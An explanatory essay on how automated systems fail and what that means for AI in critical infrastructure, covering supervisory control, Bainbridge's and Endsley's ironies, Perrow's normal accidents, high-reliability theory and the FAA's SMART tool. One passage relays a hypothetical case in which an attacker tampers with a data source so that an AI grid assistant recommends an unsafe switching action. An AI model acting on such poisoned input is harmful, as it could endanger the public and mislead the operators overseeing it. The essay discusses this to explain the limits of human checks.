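# How complex automated systems fail, and what that means for AI in critical infrastructure and high-stakes operations

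## What it means to supervise an automated system

Automation means a machine doing a task that a person did or could do. When a machine does the routine part of a job, a person such as a pilot, plant operator, benefits officer or on-call engineer usually stays responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this person the operator and their new job supervisory control, which means setting goals for the machine, watching it and intervening when needed, instead of acting directly. A takeover is the moment when the operator must resume a task that the machine was doing.

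In the autumn of 2026, staff in the control rooms that plan air traffic over the United States began to judge a picture of the traffic assembled by software instead of assembling it themselves. According to *MODERN SKIES*, a June 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation, data on weather and airport capacity had been held in different systems, and staff often had to work through numerous screens and spreadsheets before they could decide what to change. The department published this description while announcing a contract to replace the old way of working, so it is unlikely to be generous. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, now has a tool called SMART that merges about 200 streams of data, forecasts where traffic will exceed capacity and produces scheduling recommendations. Staff review each recommendation and decide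 whether to use it.

SMART is artificial intelligence (AI) in the sense that matters for supervision, because it learns its behaviour from data, whereas older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. It also works in critical infrastructure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security from the Australian research agency CSIRO, applies that term to systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services, and lists energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. A benefits office fits this definition less well than a power grid does, but its staff are in a similar position to grid operators when software sorts the claims and an officer is responsible for the decisions.

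### Four stages, and how much of each the machine does

Most of these systems automate only part of a task, so the word "automated" is too coarse to describe them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) introduced the usual way of dividing a task, into four stages: information gathering, analysis, choice and action. It proposed this division as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

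A company that runs high-voltage power lines might install an AI tool to help on hot afternoons, when air conditioning pushes up demand. In the information-gathering stage, the tool collects line loadings, weather forecasts and the list of equipment out for repair. In the analysis stage, it estimates the load at six o'clock and calculates that one line will exceed its limit. In the choice stage, it compares switching plans that would relieve the line by opening and closing circuit breakers to reroute power, and it recommends one. If the tool also sends the commands to the breakers, the action stage is automated too.

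The operator's work changes with the degree of automation, which is how much of this sequence the machine does. As Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator who receives only the forecast still has to devise a plan, and works through the state of the network while doing so. If the tool supplies a finished plan, the operator has to find any flaw in it without having gone through the steps that produced it. If the tool also operates the breakers, the plan may already be under way when the operator checks it.

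An error early in this sequence affects the later steps. If the repair list is out of date, the forecast may still be right, but the tool will compare plans for a network that no longer exists, and the one it recommends will look as orderly as any other. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an attacker tampers with a source that a grid assistant consults and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, may accept the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. The example is not an incident reported by a grid company, but it shows why approval at the end of the sequence is a weak check on a mistake at the beginning.

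The model by Parasuraman and colleagues also includes a ten-point scale of machine authority, which goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. A system's level can differ from stage to stage. The grid tool might gather data on its own but need a person's approval before it operates a breaker.

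The four stages apply to offices as well as control rooms. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) counts dashboards and reports as automated information, finding patterns in large volumes of data as automated analysis, and systems that recommend decisions from data and rules as automated choice. It also describes a trade-off examined in much of the research, in which more automation lowers perceived workload, but people may know less about the situation and miss the system's failures.

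Researchers dispute how well the model predicts what operators do. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions and real-life observations can diverge. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real systems face. It is therefore safest to use the stages to describe what the machine does, and to look for separate evidence of how the person will respond.

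### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval before acting, and "on the loop" when the machine acts without waiting but a person can stop it. The boundary between the two falls between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-point scale.

A tool that needs approval and a tool that acts unless stopped differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the grid tool needs approval and the operator is on the phone, the plan stays on the screen and the line keeps heating up. If the tool acts unless stopped, the breakers open even if the plan is bad. Neither default is safe in every case, and the speed of the process often determines the choice. For decades, protective relays have disconnected faulty power lines within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each operation. At that speed, a right to intervene is also of little use, because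 the action is over before a person can understand it.

A person "in the loop" has authority over an automated system, such as the power to approve its actions. This is easy to confuse with the much older phrase *out of the loop*, which describes operators who lack an up-to-date picture of the system because a machine has been running it. A person can be both at once. For example, a manager who signs a switching plan without knowing which lines are down has the power of approval but is out of the loop.

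Three terms for supervision failures recur in the literature. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. Mode confusion is acting as if the automation were in one operating state when it is in another. For example, an operator may believe that a grid tool is waiting for approval when a colleague on the previous shift has set it to act without approval.

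By this definition, whether someone is complacent depends on how reliable the machine has been as well as on what the person does. Someone who rarely checks a tool that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, so an evaluator needs to know how often the tool is wrong before judging the checks inadequate. That error rate is often unknown for newly installed AI.

The FAA's human factors standard tells designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, because awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively". It warns that passive monitoring can slow responses in emergencies and, in the long term, erode knowledge and skill. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that turning active controllers into passive monitors is most troublesome where society still holds the monitor responsible for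 the outcome. Most of the AI now entering critical infrastructure comes with an assurance that a human remains responsible, but that assurance doesn't show that the person has the means to prevent a failure.

### Where AI sits in late 2026

SMART is an advisory tool. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) classes it as predictive machine learning, which forecasts from data rather than generating text. Of the four stages, SMART automates information gathering and analysis, and partly automates choice.

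Several people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026) describes how specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities that handle the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Involving people at each stage could make the checking more careful, but local managers could also see little reason to question a suggestion that two other offices have already let through. The share of recommendations that managers reject would help show which is happening, but the results the FAA has publicised don't include it.

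Those results are modest so far. Limited operations began on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three large airports around Washington, and on 10 November the FAA extended the tool to all 22 of the centers that handle high-altitude traffic. Between those dates, by the agency's count, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. These figures measure efficiency, which is the tool's purpose. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the FAA did not intend it to improve safety.

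Whether the FAA tested SMART enough before expanding it is disputed. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked for the first rollout to be suspended and for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The expansion came 50 days after launch. Officials told Davis's outlet, NewsNation, that phased testing, staff training and assessments had come first. But on 24 November a group of House Democrats still called SMART "largely untested" and asked for the validation data, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The controllers' union could not help settle the question because, it told NPR, it had taken no part in the design, testing or implementation (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

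Three days after the expansion, radar and communications outages stopped departures across the country for about four hours. *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that the Transportation Secretary blamed old switches, routers and copper lines, and that SMART's maker denied any connection. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA has also ruled out the tool as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The argument is reasonable given the tool's design, but it comes from the agency that deployed the tool.

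AI reached other sectors earlier, and in some of them it already takes actions itself. The Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemicals maker JSR announced in March 2022 that, in a trial at a chemical plant, an AI system had run part of a distillation process for 35 days, adjusting valves that staff had previously operated by hand. A year later ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the system for regular use. The grid assistant that Thapa and colleagues describe is still a scenario.

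In hospitals, AI often advises staff by directing their attention. In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of Viz.AI Contact, which analyses brain scans and messages a specialist when it detects a possible stroke. A doctor still reads the scan in the usual way. Public agencies use similar tools. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the Department for Work and Pensions was using machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model only picks out cases for staff to examine, but a flag can delay a payment to somebody who needs it.

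Google's data-centre cooling is a clear example of a system that moved from advising to acting. In 2016, an AI recommended cooling settings and engineers put them into effect. In August 2018, Google announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly, within safety limits, and that operators could take back control at any time. In about two years, the engineers' role had changed from carrying out the AI's recommendations ("in the loop") to supervising the system and stepping in when needed ("on the loop").

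Official announcements will miss some of the AI in use. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", tools that staff adopt without approval or documentation, for instance to troubleshoot a fault or write code. They also find that infrastructure organisations are adopting AI agents faster than assurance methods are maturing. These agents use software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no approval between steps. This combination is difficult for supervisors, who cannot monitor a system they don't know is in use.

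Evidence on how supervision breaks down comes from accident investigations, public inquiries, laboratory experiments, measurements of skill, observations of people at work, reports of incidents with deployed AI, and trials of remedies. Two bodies of theory also address the problem. One starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people the hardest tasks.

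## Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people the hardest tasks

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published a five-page paper about the people who run automated chemical plants and similar processes. Many engineers at the time saw the operator as the unreliable part of such a system. Investigators had attributed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station partly to operator errors. Barry Strauch recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018) that managers, designers and regulators afterwards called for systems without operators. Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016.

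Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect. She reported no experiment of her own. She combined findings from psychology and observations of process plants with a few deductions, and the deductions need different tests from the findings and observations.

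### The premises

Bainbridge's argument starts with the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate, which are left to the operator. Designers can automate only what they can specify, so this is true almost by definition. Whether those tasks are also the hardest is an empirical question, and sometimes they aren't. Bainbridge herself noted that companies leave some modes of operation to people because the value of the product does not justify the cost of automating them. She called what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which is more careful than the popular claim that people are left with the hardest ones.

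Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators brought a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners overshot and made the output swing around the target. She added, without citing a study, that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. If so, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner when a fault occurs. He may also be unable to tell whether the fault or his own correction is making the output swing. Researchers have since measured this kind of decay, and their results differ by skill.

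Diagnosis also depends on practice. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. People remember little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

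Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions about what would happen next, which is more useful than a list of readings. When an alarm suddenly calls an operator to the controls, that operator has not been following the process and has to act on minimal information.

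Strauch found both difficulties in an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system and then widened its steering limits to silence alarms. They left the bridge to the second mate, who did not know about these settings. When the ship began to swing, he switched to manual steering, as he had been trained to do, and his corrections made each turn larger until the ship heeled by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The accident closely matches Bainbridge's prediction, but it can't show how much of the mate's trouble came from lack of practice, because he also lacked the information he needed, and investigators found the crew's training inadequate.

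Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance, since refined by later experiments, that after about half an hour even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor for rare faults, and somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. She pointed out that making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that a company cannot leave the job to unskilled staff either, because they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

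Bainbridge deduced that a person who must check the decisions of a computer that outperforms them "has been given an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than the person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, that judgement is a poor test of whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

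This deduction is weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A grid operator who could not have devised a switching plan in the time available may still be able to confirm that it keeps every line below its limit. Operators cannot check an answer when they have no independent measure of a good result, or no time to apply one. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

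Operators get the least practice on systems that rarely need intervention, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Her conclusion also assumes that the company still expects a person to intervene.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since skilled operators know they can cope if the automation fails. Without that confidence, she wrote, the job is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and operators have no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires.

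### Faults that automatic control conceals

The paper also describes how automatic control can hide a fault before an operator has to take over. The controller compensates for the fault as it would for any other disturbance. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level display stays normal. Only the valve's position reveals the leak, and the operator has no reason to check it. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and the level drops. By then the leak may be large. Someone working the valve by hand would have noticed having to keep opening it.

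Bainbridge therefore wanted the automation to watch for unusual movements in the variables as well as control them. She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She considered graceful degradation, a gradual decline in performance under strain, dangerous in a machine that a person has to monitor, because the decline is hard to notice. Engineers had counted graceful degradation among the advantages of people over machines.

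Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger control inputs, which masked the growing imbalance. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive from which the pilots recovered only just in time. The alert was obvious but came too late, since a warning has to come while the operator still has time to act on it.

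### Practice after automation

Automation can quickly take away operators' practice. In a hypothetical example, ten operators share 200 manual corrections a year, or 20 each. A new control system takes over 198 of them, leaving each operator an average of one correction every five years. Over a thirty-year career, that is six corrections instead of 600.

Chance spreads the cases unevenly. If each case is equally likely to fall to any of the ten operators, a given operator has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of meeting none of the ten cases in a five-year period. In a typical year, about four in five operators will have no case.

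The two cases left from the original 200 are the ones the control system could not handle, so the operators face the most unusual faults with little recent practice. To restore the old amount of practice, the company would need to simulate 198 corrections a year. Even then, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. If the next version of the control system handles nine in ten of the remaining cases, each operator will meet one every fifty years, which is longer than a career.

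The example holds only if routine corrections prepare people for difficult ones. If handling a sticky valve teaches an operator nothing about a failed sensor, the operator loses little useful practice when the valve is automated. Routine corrections are more likely to give operators a feel for the plant's behaviour than to teach them to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before.

### What AI adds to the argument

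Bainbridge asked that computers make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator could follow. Learned systems make this much harder. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, accepts Bainbridge's argument and adds five ironies about AI.

Endsley first claims that AI is still not very intelligent. It performs well on situations like those in its training data and poorly on new ones, partly because it lacks a model of cause and effect. As Bainbridge described, people are left with the tasks the automation can't handle, but those tasks now depend on the training data instead of on what a designer could specify. This part of Endsley's paper has aged the most, since her examples include the ChatGPT of early 2023 and later models can do much that it could not. It can still be hard for an operator to tell which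 tasks a newer model can't handle, though, and the other four ironies concern that difficulty.

Endsley argues that people understand a system less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Operators learn what to expect from a machine by working with it, and further training can change the machine and make that experience out of date. She also argues that people get worse at compensating for an AI's weaknesses as it becomes more capable. To compensate, they need to notice when their own awareness of the situation is poor, but a review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their awareness had very little relation to objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers she cites, 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their awareness, while 45% reported greater complacency.

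Endsley also argues that greater intelligence makes an AI's limits and biases harder to see. A person who reads the AI's recommendation first may then look for evidence that supports it, so the review is no longer independent. Her last irony is that fluent, confident language removes clues people use to judge reliability, such as the source of a statement or signs that the data conflict. Bainbridge's operator could at least treat an odd reading as a reason for doubt. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley limited the concern to uses where errors are serious, since people can tolerate a bad film recommendation.

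Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, also changes how people work. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) reviewed user studies, mostly of programmers, and found four ways the tools can lower productivity. Users shift from producing work to evaluating it. The tools rearrange the workflow, for example by adding the job of writing prompts. Their suggestions interrupt people's thinking. Easy tasks become easier, while hard ones may become harder.

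These users check output all day, so the limit on how long people can pay attention to a display where little happens hardly applies to them. The strain comes from how much they have to check and from not having written it. In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues describe, programmers using the coding assistant Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. Other studies found that the most successful users split a problem into very small pieces for the tool, but splitting the problem was the demanding part, and Copilot did not help with it. Generated code can also fail in ways that are not obvious, through subtle errors that a human programmer would be unlikely to make. The studies mostly concern early tools and measure productivity and experience, so they are better evidence that work moves towards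 evaluation than for any claim about accidents.

Ida Lindgren of Linköping University applied Bainbridge's ironies to public services in a 2024 article in *Government Information Quarterly*. She had earlier led a project on automated case handling in Swedish municipalities. Her report from that project, *Från blankett till robot* ("From form to robot"), explains why automation appeals to municipalities. They have to provide good services on limited budgets, and proponents expect software that does routine administration to reduce costs and so protect welfare.

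In a benefits office, there is rarely a single moment when a person takes over from the automation. Simkute and colleagues cite research on government decisions which found that automation often removed only the easy assignments, making the remaining work harder and more fragmented. Caseworkers in that position get daily practice on difficult files, unlike control room operators, who rarely practice the difficult tasks. But new caseworkers lose the easy files they could learn on. Bainbridge's first premise therefore applies well here, while her point about unused skills applies mainly to newcomers and to routine work.

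Mistakes by the software add to this load. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* describes a case in which denials of applications rose by 50 percent after automation. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, taking their skills with them. Carlsson, Hjärpe and Svensson (2026), in *Making digital welfare work*, call such repairs "digital compensatory work", in which professionals step in when a technology falls short of their own standards. Their exploratory literature review does not measure how common this work is. If managers see only the finished cases, staff corrections may hide the software's errors, much as an automatic controller can hide a leak by compensating for it.

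### Harder takeovers and fewer accidents

A critic can accept all of Bainbridge's premises and still favour automation, because her argument is about difficulty at takeover and has little bearing on total harm. Suppose the ten operators used to mishandle 1% of the 198 ordinary corrections and a quarter of the two difficult ones, or about 2.5 failures a year. After automation they are out of practice and mishandle half of the difficult ones, or one a year. If the control system makes no errors of its own, the plant has fewer than half as many failures, even though its operators are twice as likely to fail at a takeover.

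Fewer failures can still do more damage in total if the remaining ones are severe. If a failure in a difficult case does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, annual damage rises from about 7 units to 10. Endsley describes a similar pattern called the "lumberjack effect", a term from the psychologist Christopher Wickens, in which automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome worse when something unusual happens. Whether automation makes a plant safer overall depends on how often each kind of case occurs and how much damage it does, and neither can be worked out from an argument about human psychology.

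Aviation's safety record supports the critic. Strauch notes that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, but when he wrote, the last fatal commercial jet accident there had been in 2013. He also reports falling accident rates at refineries and nuclear plants. He credits better hardware and software, procedures, oversight and training, so automation can account for only part of the improvement. Some of the most useful devices he lists warn pilots about terrain or other aircraft but leave the flying to them, which avoids much of the problem Bainbridge described. Her paper also includes evidence in automation's favour, from a simulator study in which manual control worked better for a single control loop but an autopilot worked better in the complex environment of a cockpit.

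Strauch describes three airliner accidents between 1984 and 2013 in which pilots failed to monitor an airspeed they believed the automation was controlling. These accidents show that the problem persisted in an industry that studies its failures closely. They can't settle the matter, because Strauch chose them because they fit the argument, and a takeover that goes well rarely leads to an investigation.

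Strauch's explanation is partly economic. Designers keep adding functions, but training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to provide more than regulators require. The FAA found in 2013 that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. The airline in the 2013 accident discouraged occasional manual flying, although Bainbridge had suggested regular hands-on practice thirty years earlier. Strauch adds that automation can hide a skill that was weak from the start, as with a captain who had failed two flight examinations and later let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches.

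### If the machine could handle the rare cases too

The other reply is that a better machine would leave no tasks for people. This is logically correct, and Endsley says as much when she writes that the problems remain as long as people may need to correct the AI. In some plants, simple automation is enough to remove the need for people to step in. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

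Higher reliability alone has not removed the ironies so far. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that they remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable. In the example of the ten operators, a control system that leaves each operator one case every fifty years is far better than its predecessor, but anyone who still relies on those operators as a safeguard is relying on people who have probably never handled a real case.

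Showing that an automated plant no longer needs its operators takes a long time, because the cases that the automation can't handle are rare. By a standard statistical rule, if a plant runs for n years without such a case, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n per year. Showing that these cases occur less than once every ten years on average would therefore take 30 years without one at a single plant. A hundred identical plants could provide the same evidence in under four months, but only if those months included the conditions that cause trouble and nobody changed the software.

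Organisations also have reasons to keep a human operator that are unrelated to the machine's ability. Bainbridge expected that the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Strauch thought that regulators, companies and the public would go on demanding operators until developers could credibly assure them that a system had no hidden anomalies, which he considered impossible, at least in the near term. An operator kept for reassurance after the machine has taken over nearly all the work still bears the responsibility but has even less chance to practise for it.

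## The dispute over whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable

A year after Bainbridge's paper about people who have to take over from machines, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, no matter how good their operators are or how hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he expected them to be rare. He started from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where four failures that staff could have handled one at a time combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

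### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's book begins with an imagined morning on which someone misses a job interview. They have locked their keys in the flat and lent the spare to a friend. The neighbour's car won't start, and the bus drivers are on strike, which has made taxis impossible to find. Each problem is trivial and has a backup, but the backups fail together. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, Perrow classified an accident as a component failure accident if the designers had anticipated the interaction between the failures, and as a system accident if they had not.

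Two properties make system accidents likely. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling means a process has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A failure in the middle of the assembly line has no surprising effect at the far end, but a fault in one stage of the plant may first appear as an odd temperature in another.

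Perrow put the two properties on a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, people can understand what is happening but can't hold back the water. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can take over a class and a dean can reverse a decision. The nuclear plant's cell is the only one where operators face failures they can't understand and have no time to work out.

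Perrow thought that component failures, which he considered preventable, caused far more accidents than system interactions did. He did not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. By the same test, the FAA ground stop of November 2026 was probably a component failure, if officials were right to blame old equipment.

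Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding safeguards. Perrow's most disputed claim is that this can make a system less safe, because each added device is another part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards can also encourage people to take risks. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather rested partly on confidence in a backup seal, which failed after the first seal did.

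### Central control and local discretion

Perrow's two dimensions, tight coupling and complexity, require opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, someone with a view of the whole has to decide quickly, and everyone else has to comply. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are often the only ones who can make sense of several small failures at once, so they need the freedom to act on what they see.

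Suppose a power company loses a major line and its central control room orders substations to cut demand within a minute. The order works only if every substation obeys. But an engineer at one of them may know that a breaker is reporting the wrong position and that obeying the order would overload a second line. Allowing engineers to refuse orders would let this one prevent a blackout, but it would also let an engineer who has misread the situation cause one.

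In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be both centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems usually erred towards central control, which managers and designers tended to prefer. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the system, which would make it less efficient. He also thought that some systems that could cause catastrophes should be scaled back or abandoned.

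### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organisations that did dangerous work at speed and seldom had a disaster. They observed US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management. Roberts proposed that an organisation should count as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

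The researchers attributed these records to four habits. Leaders and staff agreed that safety mattered as much as performance. People learned from near misses and imagined failures as well as from accidents. The organisations duplicated equipment and had several people check the same thing. They also combined central and local authority. On a carrier, the chain of command governs ordinary work, but the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This combination responds directly to Perrow's dilemma. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into general advice, such as treating small lapses as warnings and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

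High-reliability theory requires only that an organisation's conduct affects how often accidents happen, not that it can prevent them all. If two carriers of the same design have very different accident records, complexity and coupling can't explain the difference. The theory also gives managers options short of closing the plant, which may help explain its popularity. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note from a US health agency, observes that writers on health care cite high-reliability theory more often than they cite Perrow.

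Dulac and colleagues, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The original researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather. A sailor's power to abort a landing works because it goes in one direction only and the conditions for using it are simple. Dulac and colleagues also argue that Roberts's test is too easy to pass, since almost any hazardous organisation could be said to avoid disaster every second. Accidents per landing would be a fairer measure, on which carriers do rather badly compared with many other high-risk activities.

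These objections weaken the claim that good habits can make any system safe, but they do less to weaken the claim that habits matter. People created the spacing between aircraft and have to maintain it every day, often under pressure to move more traffic, so the slack that makes air traffic control safe is partly the organisation's achievement.

### Sagan's test on nuclear near misses

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by asking which better explained each accident and near miss he studied in the US nuclear weapons system. The case seemed to favour high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had put great effort into nuclear safety and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. According to *Accidents, Normal*, however, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate.

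In a 1979 near miss, the United States began preparing to retaliate after computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes the false alert to data from a training tape entering the warning system at the same time as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, a coincidence that would have been hard to predict.

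Sagan also added two explanations to Perrow's. People in these organisations had limited information and attention, and the groups within them had their own interests to protect. As a result, training was often ineffective, and units drew the wrong lessons from accidents or none. This failure to learn is the most serious part of his case against the high-reliability researchers, because their argument depends on organisations learning from near misses.

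The near misses are harder to interpret, because each shows both that failures combined in a dangerous way and that something stopped them before a catastrophe. Perrow's supporters emphasise the dangerous combination, while their opponents emphasise that it was stopped. A study of incidents can't show how much of the good outcome was luck, and a single organisation with an unusual mission is a narrow basis for a general rule.

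### Safety as a control problem

Dulac and colleagues reject both schools because, in their view, Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both assume that accidents begin when something fails. But an accident can also happen when every part works as its designers intended, which matters a great deal for software. Nancy Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control over the system's behaviour.

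The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, illustrates the method. An analyst starts with a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always satisfy. Here, the descent engines had to stay on until the craft reached the ground. The controller was the onboard software, which used sensors in the landing legs to update its process model, a representation of the current state of what it controls. Once the model showed that the craft had landed, the software shut down the engines.

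The legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a landing, which is what its engineers had been told it meant, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed. A backup computer running the same software would have received the same signal and made the same mistake. The fault was in the control loop, where misleading feedback made the process model wrong and nothing corrected it before the software acted.

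A person who supervises an automated controller needs two such models, one of the process and one of the automation. Mode confusion is an error in the model of the automation. The same analysis applies to institutions. In Walkerton, Ontario, about 2,400 people became ill and seven died from contaminated water after the government had closed its testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials continued to believe the water was safe.

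To prevent accidents, an analyst using STAMP identifies the constraints, works out how each level of the organisation enforces them, and looks for changes that could weaken that enforcement over time. The last step addresses a weakness of most safety reviews, which examine a system as it was on the day of approval. The evidence Dulac and colleagues offer for the method consists of applications, including the space shuttle programme and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. These show that analysts can use it on real organisations, but it would take a comparison of accident rates to show whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

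Their disagreement with Perrow is also smaller than they suggest. They say redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considered, but his encyclopedia article recommends making systems simpler and more loosely coupled, which is close to their own advice. The main difference is that Perrow doubted owners would accept the resulting loss of efficiency and thought some systems would remain too dangerous to run.

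### Whether Perrow's theory can be tested

Critics argue that complexity and coupling are too loosely defined to test, and the disagreement over how to classify air traffic control supports them. *Accidents, Normal* lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems, but notes that separation rules and narrow routes have loosened its coupling somewhat. The high-reliability researchers treated air traffic control as a hard case for Perrow's theory, while Dulac and colleagues say it was never one. Without an agreed measure, each side can classify a safe system to suit its theory.

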